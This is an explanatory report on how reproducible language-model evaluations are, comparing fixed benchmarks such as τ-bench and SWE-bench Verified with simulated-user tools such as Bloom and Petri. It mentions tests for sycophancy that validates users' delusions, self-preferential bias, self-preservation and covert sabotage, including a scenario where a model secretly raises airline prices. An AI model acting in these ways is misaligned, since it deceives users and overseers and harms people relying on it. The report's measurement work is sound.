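# Reproducibility of evaluations with simulated users compared with fixed benchmarks

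## Two ways to test a model: fixed tasks and simulated conversations

An evaluation of a language model is an automated test in which a program sends the model an input, records the output and applies a scoring rule. Companies use evaluations when deciding whether to release a model, and outside researchers use them to compare models from different companies. Both groups need to know whether running the test again would lead them to the same conclusion.

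The reproducibility of an evaluation depends heavily on where its inputs come from. In a fixed benchmark, people prepare the inputs in advance, and every model receives the same ones on every run. One example is the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the model receives an issue from a popular Python project and passes if its fix makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the others. In a simulated conversation, a second language model plays a person and writes its messages as the conversation unfolds. The inputs differ between runs and between models because each message depends on what the tested model has just written.

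This report uses the same terms for both designs. The *target model* is the model under test, together with any software that gives it access to tools. A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the human side of the conversation. A *scenario* is the description a conversation starts from, covering the situation, the user's goal and character, and any tools. A *rollout* is one complete conversation generated from a scenario, and its written record is the *transcript*. A *suite* is the full set of scenarios or tasks behind one reported score. A *judge* is a language model that reads a rollout and scores it. The *harness* is the software that runs the suite, connects the models and computes the score. Other writers use different terms. Anthropic's engineers, for instance, write "trial" for one attempt at a task and "grader" for anything that scores it, including ordinary code.

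### A fixed task with a generated conversation

Some abilities only show in conversation. A customer's first message rarely contains everything a shop assistant needs, so the assistant has to find out the rest, check it against the rules and get the customer's consent before acting. A single prompt that contains all the facts doesn't test these abilities. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, made this criticism of earlier benchmarks for AI agents, meaning models that act through tools. Older dialogue test sets contained only conversations collected in advance, and researchers who wanted a live user either programmed one from rules or recruited people on crowdsourcing platforms. Yao and colleagues used a language model as the user instead.

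Their retail test uses a database for a fictional shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The target model gets a policy document and 15 tools, seven of which change the database. The simulated user, GPT-4 in the original experiments, gets an instruction that the target model can't see, so the target model has to learn the request through conversation. The simulated user can't see the tool calls.

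In one of the 115 retail tasks, the simulated user plays a customer named Yusuf Rossi, with a zip code and an order number. He wants to exchange a mechanical keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a smart thermostat that works with Apple HomeKit for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with an RGB backlight, he will take one with no backlight. He is detail-oriented and wants everything dealt with in one go.

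Yao and colleagues show a run of this task with GPT-4o as the target model. The simulated user opened by mentioning a couple of exchanges, and GPT-4o requested an email address to verify the customer. The instruction contains no email address, so the simulated user improvised plausibly, declining to share one in a chat and offering the name and zip code instead. GPT-4o looked up the customer, the order and the keyboard's variants, and found that the preferred version was unavailable. The simulated user settled for the version with no backlight and confirmed. GPT-4o then called the exchange tool for the keyboard alone, which changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". When the simulated user brought up the thermostat, GPT-4o found the right replacement and got a second confirmation, but the tool returned an error because it accepts only delivered orders. GPT-4o then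 passed the case to a human agent.

The harness checks the final database, and a run can pass only if that database matches the one the task's annotated changes would produce. Here, the annotation is a single exchange call covering both items. This run failed because the database included the keyboard exchange but not the thermostat exchange. Yao and colleagues blame GPT-4o, because under the policy document the exchange tool works only once and the agent should collect all the items first. But chance also played a part. When GPT-4o asked for the item details, the simulated user happened to describe only the keyboard. An equally faithful reply could have listed both items, and GPT-4o might then have put both into one call.

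The score for a run is $r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$, where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is the database check, and the second checks that the target model's messages contain any information the user needed, such as a refund amount. Neither factor covers procedure, so a target model that skips the required confirmation can still pass, as Yao and colleagues concede. The end-state check scores differently worded conversations the same way, provided the instruction allows only one correct outcome. Writing such instructions took a lot of manual work. The team rewrote them after trial runs, ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo, and inspected the tasks that it rarely or never solved. They also read 40 failed GPT-4o runs and traced four of the failures to a typo or an ambiguity in the instruction, which they then fixed.

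So the task, the starting database and the scoring rule stay constant while the user's words change. Yao and colleagues treat the changing words as useful. They set the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, to 0 for the target model and to 1.0 for the simulated user, and they introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k: the probability that a target model succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task. If a task has *n* attempts and *c* of them succeed, the estimate is

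$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

Six successes in eight attempts at a task, for example, give a pass^2 of 15/28, or about 0.54. GPT-4o, the best model tested, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. It could therefore solve many tasks on one attempt and fail them on another, even with the same instruction and the same database.

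### Generated scenarios

Simulating the user doesn't keep a published test from leaking into training data. τ-bench's instructions are public, so they can end up in the training data of later models, whose scores may then reflect memorization. When Anthropic announced Bloom, a tool that generates whole test suites, it gave this leakage as one motive. The other was that models improve until an old test no longer measures anything of interest.

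Bloom starts from a description of a behaviour. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used it to measure, among other things, delusional sycophancy, in which a model validates and worsens a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs instead of bringing the user back to reality. They supplied a definition and two real examples of health-related sycophancy, set the conversation length to five turns, and switched off the target model's extended reasoning.

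The pipeline has four stages. In *understanding*, a model reads the definition and the examples and writes an account of what the behaviour is, how it comes about and why it matters, which the later stages use. In *ideation*, a model generates the scenarios. Each has a situation, a user, a system prompt for the target model (the standing instructions it receives before the conversation) and an example of how the behaviour might appear. A scenario for delusional sycophancy might feature a user who believes they can communicate telepathically with their pet. In *rollout*, a model turns the scenario into an actual system prompt and first message, then plays the user, adapting to each reply to try to bring out the behaviour. It stops when it succeeds or runs out of turns. In *judgment*, a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and another model writes a report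 on the whole suite.

The main metric is the elicitation rate, the share of rollouts that score at least 7. With 100 rollouts per suite and Claude Opus 4.1 in all the evaluator roles, the rate for delusional sycophancy was 0.88 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.02 for Kimi K2 Thinking. There is no database to check, so these results depend entirely on the judge's scores. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their labels with the scores of 11 candidate judges. The rank correlation was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B, which is a reason to treat the choice of judge as part of the test.

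For some behaviours, the scenarios cannot be the same for every target model. One example is self-preferential bias, the tendency of a model to favour itself when it should judge neutrally. In a typical scenario, the target model must choose between several equally good abstracts of a research paper, one of which is attributed to it. The model that writes the scenario therefore needs the target model's name, so the text differs between targets.

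### Three things called "seed"

Bloom's *seed configuration* is a file of settings, such as the behaviour description, the example transcripts, the model for each stage and the length of the conversation. Gupta and colleagues urge users to cite every Bloom score together with this file.

Petri, an earlier Anthropic tool, is for exploration. A researcher writes a *seed instruction* describing a situation in ordinary English, such as a patient who believes their doctor is poisoning them through an IV drip. An "auditor" model then plays the user, simulates any tools, and can roll the conversation back to try another approach. A judge scores the transcript on 36 default dimensions so that researchers can find the conversations worth reading. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) came with 111 seed instructions and a warning that a model's overall scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, though the relative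 values are generally informative. The suggested approach is to discover a behaviour with Petri and then use Bloom to measure how common it is. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

A *random seed* is a number that starts a random number generator so that its draws can be repeated. The Python code that generates τ-bench's fictional customers picks names, streets and zip codes at random, and with a fixed random seed it would produce the same customers every time. Most programmers use "seed" in this sense, but seed configurations and seed instructions do not make random draws repeatable.

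The first two kinds of seed have started to overlap, because one now produces the other. Anthropic has handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, and the current version of Bloom runs on Petri. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the software saves each generated scenario in a folder named "seeds", and the scenario then serves as the auditor's seed instructions.

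Why does a Bloom seed configuration yield new transcripts on every run? Because it settles which models do the work and what they work from, and leaves their sampling free. The ideation model draws a fresh set of scenarios. Even from an identical scenario, the rollout model can phrase the first message differently, the target model can answer differently, and the next user message follows from that answer, so two conversations that begin a few words apart can end up far apart. In the published comparison of 16 models, Gupta and colleagues also generated separate suites for each model, which means that the models did not face a common set of scenarios. The newer software makes it easy to avoid this part of the problem, since a researcher can generate the scenarios once, edit them and leave the files in place for every later run. The conversations themselves still vary. (Bloom can also hold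 the prompts constant, in single-turn tests.)

### Three levels of reproducibility

Gupta and colleagues call Bloom's evaluations reproducible, but they acknowledge in the same document that Bloom cannot guarantee identical conditions across runs. The two statements are compatible because "reproducible" can refer to several claims, some stronger than others.

The strictest form of reproducibility is *the same transcript*, where a rerun yields the same conversation word for word. This helps an engineer track down a fault, but it is less clearly useful for scoring a model. An exact repeat of the Yusuf Rossi conversation would end in the same failure every time, and would not show how GPT-4o does when the customer names both items at once.

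Let $S_A$ be the score of model A in one run of the suite, and let $\mu_A = \mathbb{E}[S_A]$ be its average over all the runs that the same set-up could produce. The evaluation is reproducible at the level of *the same expected score* if $\mu_A$ does not change when somebody else runs it, or runs it again next month. Individual scores will still vary around $\mu_A$. Gupta and colleagues mean something close to this when they write that suites from one seed configuration measure the same underlying behaviour, and they report that elicitation rates generally vary little between repetitions.

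*The same conclusion* means that reruns agree on which of two models is better, that is, on the sign of $S_A - S_B$. For someone choosing between models this is often the only level that matters, and an evaluation can have it without the others or lack it in spite of them. Suppose that two models have true elicitation rates of 30% and 40%, and that each run uses 100 independent rollouts per model. The standard error of the difference is

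$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{100}} \approx 0.067,$$

so the real gap of 0.10 is only about one and a half standard errors wide. Roughly one run in fifteen would put the two models in the wrong order, although both expected scores are perfectly stable. Now suppose that a stricter judge halves both rates, to 15% and 20%. Neither score reproduces any more, but the order of the expected scores is unchanged.

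Anthropic measured self-preferential bias in four Claude models for the system card (the safety report published with a model) of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gupta and colleagues measured it again with Bloom, using three suites of 50 rollouts per model, and got the same ranking, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. The numbers do not match because the system card gives the change in a model's preference when an option bears its own name, while Bloom gives the share of rollouts in which the model prefers itself.

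## What a fixed benchmark holds constant and what it does not

The hypothetical comparison of 30% with 40% treated the two models' rollouts as unrelated. When each model gets different scenarios, one can score worse just because its set is harder. A fixed benchmark prevents this by giving both models the same tasks. A hard task tends to lower both scores, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference between them.

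Suppose that models A and B each attempt the same $n$ tasks once. Let $a_i$ be 1 if A solves task $i$ and 0 if it fails, and define $b_i$ in the same way for B. The gap between the scores, $S_A - S_B$, is the average of the differences $d_i = a_i - b_i$. If the tasks are independent draws from a larger pool of similar tasks, the variance of this average is $\operatorname{Var}(d)/n$. Since $d = a - b$, that equals

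$$\operatorname{Var}(S_A - S_B) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(a) + \operatorname{Var}(b) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(a,b)}{n}.$$

The covariance is positive when the models tend to solve the same tasks. If each model is tested on its own tasks, the covariance is zero and the variance of the gap is larger.

For example, let A solve 70% and B 65% of 500 shared tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results. The variances are $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ and $0.65 \times 0.35 = 0.2275$, and the covariance is $0.5\sqrt{0.21 \times 0.2275} \approx 0.109$. The standard errors of the gap are

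$$\text{paired: } \sqrt{\frac{0.4375 - 0.218}{500}} \approx 0.021, \qquad \text{unpaired: } \sqrt{\frac{0.4375}{500}} \approx 0.030.$$

A gap of 5 points is 2.4 standard errors with pairing and 1.7 without. The usual 5% significance test requires 1.96, so only the paired test detects the difference. If the models ran on separate tasks, each would need about 1,000 tasks to match the paired test's precision. In this example, both models solve about 282 tasks and both fail about 107. The gap comes entirely from the other 111 tasks, of which A alone solves 68 and B alone solves 43.

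Other sciences have long analysed experiments this way. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) helped bring the practice into language-model evaluation, where developers usually published a table of scores with the highest in bold. Miller calls the gain from pairing "free" because it needs no extra runs. To run the paired test, however, a reader needs the results for each task, or at least the correlation between the two sets of results, in addition to the two scores and their standard errors.

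### Variation from the tasks and from the attempts

A score can vary because the benchmark's makers might have picked other tasks, and because the target model might do better or worse on another attempt at the same ones. Let $x_i$ be the share of attempts at task $i$ that the target model would pass in the long run. If it makes $K$ attempts at each of $n$ tasks, Miller's formula for the variance of its score becomes, for pass-or-fail tasks,

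$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right).$$

The first term of the variance comes from the choice of tasks, and the second comes from the attempts. If the $x_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the terms are 1/12 and 1/6 for a single attempt. Making four attempts per task halves the total variance, but no number of attempts can remove more than two-thirds of it. Rerunning a fixed benchmark measures only the second term, because the tasks never change.

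In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured that second kind of variation on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models: Qwen3-32B, a version of it trained further for programming called DeepSWE-preview, and the much larger Devstral-2. Each model worked in two scaffolds, which are programs that give a model its tools and return their results. The scaffolds were nano-agent, a minimal one the team wrote, and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used in its training. The team ran every combination ten times at the model's recommended temperature and ten times at temperature 0, for a total of 60,000 attempts and 1.88 million tool calls. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation over the ten runs.

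| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in the study, two single runs of an unchanged agent will differ by 2 points or more about one time in three. Developers often announce improvements of that size on the strength of one run. (A later section deals with how many runs are enough.)

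DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent shows how much the fixed tasks help. At temperature 1.0 its score averaged 31.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Now imagine that every run drew 500 new tasks from a large pool of similar ones. Each result would be an independent pass or fail with probability 0.314, so the standard deviation would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.314 \times 0.686}{500}} \approx 0.021,$$

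or 2.1 points. Keeping the same tasks therefore cuts the spread between runs by about half. In terms of variance, the choice of tasks would account for roughly three-quarters of the total and the attempts for one quarter. These shares are rough, because ten runs pin down a standard deviation only loosely, and they differ between set-ups. For the same model in R2E-Gym, the same arithmetic gives about half and half.

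The smaller figure is right for a claim about these 500 tasks, but a claim about how well DeepSWE-preview fixes Python issues in general needs the larger one. Averaging all ten runs would only reduce that from 2.1 points to about 1.8. Even 1.8 may be too low, because the 500 tasks come from just 12 repositories, and tasks from one repository may be easy or hard together. Miller found this kind of dependence in DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one that treats the questions as independent.

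The ten attempts at each task also show how the randomness is distributed across tasks. In R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solves an estimated 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and its pass^5, the share it solves all five times, is 15.5%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of being solved, the last two figures would be about 88% and 0.5%. If each task had the same outcome on every attempt, both would be 34.4%. The agent falls between these two cases. It reliably solves some tasks, reliably fails many, and has mixed results on a large group.

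The scaffold makes a far bigger difference than any of this. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in the nano-agent scaffold but 34.9% of the same tasks in R2E-Gym, at the same temperature. Readers therefore cannot fully interpret a score from the benchmark's name alone. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the research group runs only the 484 of 500 tasks it could validate on its own infrastructure, and that it substantially upgraded its scaffold in February 2026.

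### How two runs of one task come apart

A fixed benchmark for agents fixes only the start of each attempt. The model receives the same issue and the same repository each time, but what it sees next depends on which files it reads and which commands it runs. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs token by token (a token is a word or part of one). For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first difference was the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0. Since each token affects the probabilities of all later ones, an early difference can grow over the rest of the attempt.

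In one task, Qwen3-32B had to change how a class called Paginator works in Django, a Python web framework. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. In the first run, the model then planned to search for the Paginator class, while in the second it planned to check Django's source code. The plans were nearly the same, but in the first run the model searched one file whose location it had assumed, and in the second it searched a whole directory. In the first run, it eventually put the new method in the wrong place, broke the file's syntax and failed. In the second, it saw more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

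Similarly, the Yusuf Rossi conversation could have gone differently if the customer had mentioned both items at once. But a search command normally returns the same lines whenever a model runs it on the same files, whereas a simulated user can answer the same question in different words each time.

### Why temperature 0 does not fix the output

At each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable one, so the output should depend only on the prompt. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that evaluations commonly rely on this for both the judge and the target model. Yet scores varied between runs in all six temperature-0 set-ups in the table. Their standard deviations were between 1.0 and 1.8 points, and none was lower than at the recommended temperature. Ten runs are too few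 to show that temperature 0 makes scores less stable, but there is no sign that it makes them more stable.

The trouble starts because computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an example in which a computer evaluates $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to the much larger number. The computer evaluates $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. A language model's calculations contain very long sums, and adding the terms in a different order can alter the last digits of the token probabilities. If the two most likely tokens are almost tied, this can swap their order.

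*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a common explanation for why the order of addition can change between two runs of the same program. A graphics processor (GPU) works on many parts of a sum at once, and the order depends on how it schedules them. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, disputes this. Its engineers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits each time. They attribute the differences to batching. A server handles requests from many users together, and the GPU routines split up their sums differently for small and large batches to keep the whole chip busy. The arithmetic for the same prompt can therefore vary slightly with how many other people are using the server.

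The engineers tested their explanation by asking a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens and first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The engineers then replaced the standard routines with *batch-invariant* ones, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that batching caused the differences on a single server, because the new routines left the GPU's parallel scheduling in place.

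Changing the hardware causes the same kind of problem. Yuan and colleagues ran four smaller models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME'24 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 points across the combinations. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On the larger MATH500 set, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. In 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on AIME'24 disappeared. Finer rounding makes it much rarer for two tokens to swap places, but doesn't rule it out.

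The guarantee from batch-invariant routines holds only for one combination of hardware and software, and the routines are slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's own speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, with an average slowdown of about 34%. At its release, this version didn't cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, or models spread over more than two GPUs. Evaluators who use a model through a company's online service can't install the routines on the company's servers.

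*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a random seed makes the random choice among tokens repeatable, while batch-invariant software makes the probabilities themselves repeatable. Above temperature 0, an exact rerun needs both, which is why LMSYS added a seed for each request to SGLang. Rounding also matters at these temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the effect of rounding is largest for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. The effect was similar in size for different models, so it is unlikely to explain a consistent gap between two of them.

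Even if it made outputs fully deterministic, temperature 0 would often be a poor choice for scoring. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks in nano-agent at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at 0, so the second score doesn't measure the agent as its developers recommend using it. Miller also warns that a lower temperature can hide variation instead of removing it. Suppose a model's chances of answering a set of true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, it gets every question with a chance above one half right and every other question wrong. Repeated attempts then agree, but the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, and more attempts can't reduce it.

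### When the same tasks stop measuring the same thing

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to repair an older benchmark. It had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers assigned to each, and kept 500. On 23 February 2026 the company announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the set and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and to models' exposure to the problems during training.

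OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, with at least six engineers checking each one. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests require details that are missing from the task description. In a problem from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests check for work beyond what the task describes. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

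The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose because a strong model had trouble with them, but that is still about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that solved everything else would score 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Most of the remaining room for improvement was therefore in tasks that an agent could hardly pass on merit.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from around Django 4.1. To look for more cases like this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for 15 turns. GPT-5 had been given the answers, so another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. For some tasks, all three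 models could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem. This shows that they had been exposed to those tasks, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points the exposure added to any model's score.

Pairing does not correct for faulty tests. A test that no model can pass gives $d_i = 0$ and only shrinks the measured gap between two models. A test that requires a function name the task never mentions is worse, because it favours whichever model has seen the original fix. The paired standard error would be just as small, and the comparison would be wrong by the same amount on every rerun.

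OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in place of the old one, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a similar audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated pipeline with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate team of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some of the faults can raise scores instead of lowering them, because the tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Leading models' scores on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and it is hard to say how much of that rise reflects real improvement.

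One way to limit training exposure is to keep the questions private and change them for every test. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) draws 1,000 questions for each evaluation from a private bank of more than 220,000 university exam questions in Chinese. It tests each model at least three times and reports the score as a percentage of a reference model's. Comparisons between models are less precise than they would be if every model answered the same questions. For two models that score about 91%, with 3,000 separate questions each, the standard error of the gap can be as large as 0.7 points. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.23 and 91.07, too close to tell which is better.

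## How variation enters a generated conversation

LLMEval-Fair draws new questions for every run, but it selects them all before the target model answers any. In a generated conversation, the simulated user writes new inputs until the last turn, based partly on the target model's replies. Chance therefore affects the inputs at more points, and an early difference between runs has more time to grow.

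### One evaluation, run twice

In this hypothetical example, a researcher runs Bloom's test of delusional sycophancy on Monday and again on Tuesday with the same seed configuration, models and software. The two runs can differ at every step described below.

Variation enters first through the scenarios. The ideation model might write about a user who talks telepathically with their pet in one run, and about a user who finds hidden messages in traffic lights in the next. Even if both suites contain a telepathic pet, one version may have the user about to stop the animal's medication, which gives the target model a stronger reason to object. Because one model writes all the scenarios in a suite, the whole suite may lean towards mild or severe delusions.

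Even in the same scenario, the user may open by saying that the cat has warned them about a neighbour, or may only ask whether animals can sense people's thoughts. The second opening gives the target model almost no delusion to validate or correct. The target model might then ask how the user knows what the cat means, or praise the bond between them. After a gentle question, the user may drop the subject, insist, or produce new evidence.

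This test has no tools, but in the Bloom tests that do, the model that plays the user also invents the tools' output. In the sabotage evaluation, for example, the target model may work in an airline's management system with secret instructions to raise the prices of certain flights. The system doesn't exist, so when the target model requests a list of flights, the rollout model writes one. On a rerun, the list can have different flights, different prices or a new approval step that makes sabotage harder. τ-bench avoids this variation by using a stored database.

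Finally, the judge can give the same transcript different scores. A change from 6 to 7 raises the elicitation rate, while a change from 2 to 4 has no effect on it.

The harness also adds some variation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists retry policies, timeouts and slow services among the causes of differences between trials. When a reply arrives late, the harness may abandon the conversation in one run and retry in another. The results can then differ even if the models would have written the same words.

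### How one reply changes the rest of the test

Write $s$ for the scenario, $u_t$ for the user's message at turn $t$, $a_t$ for the target model's reply, and $h_t$ for everything in the conversation before that turn. For a conversation of $T$ turns, the probability of a particular transcript is

$$P(\text{transcript} \mid s) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} U(u_t \mid s, h_t)\, A(a_t \mid h_t, u_t),$$

where $U$ describes the simulated user and $A$ the target model. Swapping in another target model changes only $A$. But $h_t$ contains the earlier replies, so from the second turn on the user's messages change as well. Two target models that start from one scenario face the same simulated user, in the sense that the same rule produces its messages, and yet they soon face different messages. Invented tool results have the same effect.

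Simulated users react to what an assistant writes, as real customers do, and an evaluation of conversation should partly capture this. An agent that asks a clear question deserves credit for the clear answer it gets. The drawback is that a gap between two models' scores reflects both how each model handled its situation and which situation it ended up in.

In Bloom, the target model's replies also affect how long the conversation lasts, because the rollout model stops once it has brought out the behaviour. It may stop after one leading question if the target complies, but it keeps pressing a resistant target until the turns run out. When Gupta and colleagues allowed up to 25 turns in the test for self-preferential bias, the evaluator ended 45% of the runs early.

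*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) measures how far conversations from the same starting point can diverge. The experiment split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, including programming and mathematics problems, into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Each of fifteen models attempted every instruction ten times. The paper measured unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the ten scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average gap was about 50 points, more than double the gap when the models received the whole instruction at once. Most of the tasks are pass-or-fail, so a gap of 50 means that roughly half of the instructions produced a real mixture of successes and failures.

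The drop in performance came from spreading the pieces over several turns rather than from splitting the text. When the models received all the pieces in a single message, they kept about 95% of their average performance. Over several turns, they often proposed a full answer before they had all the information and filled the gaps with assumptions. They then relied too heavily on those early attempts, so a bad guess in the first turn could affect the rest of the conversation.

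Such drift can occur without a simulated user, as the two Django runs showed. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one agent attempted a task three times from the same starting state and scored between 0 and 0.679. Scores varied most on complex tasks that involve several applications, where the agent has more decisions to make.

Temperature 0 does not prevent variation either. *VitaBench* (2025), a benchmark from the Chinese company Meituan, simulates a customer who needs help with things like food delivery and travel bookings. Its main experiments all ran at temperature 0. On the 100 tasks that span several services, Claude Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning succeeded on 21.8% of attempts. It solved 47% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 3% all four times.

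### Repeating one stage of Bloom at a time

Gupta and colleagues ran three kinds of repeat, each starting from a different point in the pipeline. To compare 16 models on four behaviours, they generated three complete suites of 100 rollouts for every pair of model and behaviour, so everything from the scenarios to the judge's scores could vary. The standard deviations of the elicitation rate were mostly small.

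That is encouraging, but three suites give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. If the rates follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. The expected spread also depends on the rate. If the rollouts are independent and each shows the behaviour with probability $p$, the standard deviation over suites of 100 is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/100}$. For delusional sycophancy, that is 1.4 points at Kimi K2 Thinking's rate of 0.02 and 3.2 points at Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.88, and it would be 5 points at a rate of 0.5. A small standard deviation for a model with a rate near 0 or 1 is therefore weak evidence that the test would be equally stable for a model with a rate near 0.5.

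The second kind of repeat kept the scenarios and generated new conversations. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times and compared the spread of the judge's scores with their average. Scores varied little for scenarios that almost always or almost never brought out the behaviour, and varied most for scenarios with middling averages. They found the same pattern when they generated five variants of each of 10 base scenarios.

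Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a scenario that succeeds nearly every time can't vary much. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, 0.09 at $p = 0.9$ and almost zero at $p = 0.99$. Scores between 1 and 10 with an average of $m$ have a variance of at most $(10-m)(m-1)$, which falls to zero as $m$ approaches 1 or 10. But a middling average doesn't guarantee high variance, since a scenario could average 5.5 by scoring 5 or 6 every time. The middling scenarios did in fact vary widely, and Gupta and colleagues explain that small differences in the interaction can change the outcome.

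As with a fixed benchmark, rerunning a suite with the same scenarios measures only the second term of Miller's variance formula. With one rollout per scenario, that term is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over the scenarios divided by their number, where $p_i$ is the long-run rate for scenario $i$. Two suites of 100 scenarios can therefore have the same expected rate of 50% but vary by different amounts between reruns. If half the scenarios always bring out the behaviour and half never do, every rerun gives exactly 50%. If every scenario has a 50% chance, the standard deviation between reruns is 5 percentage points. The first suite may still be worse at separating two similar models, because a small difference in tendency is unlikely to change the outcome of a scenario that always or never brings out the behaviour.

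In the third kind of repeat, the judges rescored the same transcripts. Each judge scored 50 transcripts five times, with a slightly altered prompt each time so that the server couldn't reuse stored computations. The Claude judges were very consistent, and Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score. GPT-5's scores varied much more, particularly on self-preservation and reasoning unfaithfulness, and they varied even more without extended reasoning. They also varied more on transcripts with higher average scores, where the judge found signs of the behaviour. These repeats don't show whether the scores are accurate, since a judge can give the same wrong score five times.

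These results help explain another experiment, in which Gupta and colleagues repeated three whole suites five times each. The self-preservation suite, with GPT-5 as the evaluator and Grok 4 as the target model, varied most. The researchers attribute this to GPT-5's inconsistent judging and to the length of the conversations. Comparing the suites couldn't have identified the cause, because they differ in behaviour, evaluator and target model. The evidence that GPT-5 judges inconsistently comes from the repeated scoring.

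### Dividing the variance in EVA-Bench

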